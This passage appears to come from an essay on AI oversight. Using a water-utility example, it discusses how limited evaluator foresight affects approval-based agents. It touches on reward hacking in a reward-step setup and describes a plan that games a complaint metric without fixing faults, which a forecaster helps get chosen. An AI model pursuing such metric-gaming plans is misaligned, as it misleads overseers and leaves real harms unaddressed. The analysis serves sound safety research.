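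Cassi's forecasting system divides its work. It generates smaller questions, searches for relevant news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. A system built this way can forecast well, but it's unclear how much the division helps because the published results don't compare the system with the same models answering each question directly.

TASTE provides some evidence about discussion between people, though not about its effect on accuracy. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers' preferences matched those of others who had not taken part in the same discussion:

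| How confident the researcher was | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly confident | 59% | 68% |
| Any level of confidence | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase agreement overall. It may have helped people recognize which of their judgments were reliable, but the strongly confident group was small, so the improvement could be due to chance. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can correct without improving anyone's foresight. Others were about how well a technique would work, which only an experiment could settle.

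### Actions that require less foresight

Developers can also reduce how far ahead an evaluator has to look. Suppose the new chemical would save the town 10 points, but lead contamination would cost it 100. The utility could first run the chemical through a test rig of old pipes for eighteen months, giving up 1 point of savings. If the test is reliable, these are the net results:

| Choice | If the chemical is safe | If it releases lead |
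|---|---|---|
| Switch now | 10 | −90 |
| Test first | 9 | 0 |
| Never switch | 0 | 0 |

If the manager can only switch now or never, she will approve the switch unless she thinks the chance of lead is above 10 percent. If she can test first, she will choose the test whenever she thinks the chance is above about 1.1 percent. She then needs only enough doubt to want a test, not an accurate forecast. If the actual chance is 30 percent, switching now would lose 20 points on average, while testing first would gain 6.3.

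Her rating still has to reflect her doubt. If she rounds a 2 percent risk down to zero, as people tend to do on coarse scales, she will approve the immediate switch. Small risks can also add up when an agent divides a project into short steps. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1 percent chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is about 39 percent. An evaluator who rates each step separately may still approve all 50.

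Short steps help most when the result of each step is known before the next decision. In the DeepMind team's camera grid, counting several steps of actual reward made up for unreliable approval but also made hacking easier to learn.

AI research provides a more realistic example of learning from early results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems. They could design an experiment, see its result and then choose the next one, while a separate AI wrote the code. To reach the same score, the best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

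TASTE and TasteVal used different tasks and measures, so the much better results in TasteVal don't prove that feedback caused the difference. But feedback makes it easier to recover from a poor first guess. A researcher whose experiment fails after an hour can try something else, while someone who approves a four-month project in advance doesn't have that chance.

An agent could also consult its evaluator before acting, as in Christiano's bridge example, where a call takes only five minutes. To know when to ask, the agent has to recognize when its prediction of the evaluator's approval is unreliable. It could swap the order of two proposals and consult the evaluator if the predicted preference changes. In TASTE, models whose predictions depended more on the order tended to be less accurate.

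Consulting the evaluator corrects errors in the agent's model of the evaluator, but it doesn't give the evaluator new knowledge about the future. If the water manager has never heard of the lead problem, she will still approve the chemical when the agent asks her directly. Asking her helps only if it leads her to check the town's pipe records or ask a chemist.

### When a better forecast leads to a worse choice

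The DeepMind team's warning about prediction markets also applies to AI forecasters and trained rankers, which can correctly predict that a plan will score well without showing that it will do so for a bad reason.

Suppose the water utility receives 1,000 complaints a year, each about a real fault, and the manager rates plans by how much they will reduce complaints. An agent considers repairing the worst pipes or replacing the complaints telephone line with an online form. The manager thinks the form will have little effect on the number of complaints. An AI forecaster correctly predicts that many older customers will give up trying to complain.

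| Plan | Complaints, manager's forecast | Complaints, AI's correct forecast | Actual faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the worst pipes | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Introduce the online form | 950 | 400 | 1,000 |

The manager rates the repairs higher when she uses her own forecasts, but she prefers the online form when she uses the AI's. The form reduces complaints by 600 without fixing any faults, and she would reject it if she knew why complaints would fall.

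She could ask for a forecast of faults instead of complaints. This would solve the problem here, but an agent that searches thousands of plans may find one that changes how the utility counts faults. She could also ask the AI to explain its forecast, though she would have to judge whether the explanation was complete.

A more cautious approach is for the manager to rate each plan by the benefits she understands, and to let the AI lower that rating by predicting harm but not raise it by predicting benefits. She would then choose the repairs over the online form, because the AI's forecast could not raise her low rating of the form. The AI could still warn her about the lead. However, she would also pass over good plans whose benefits only the AI could foresee.
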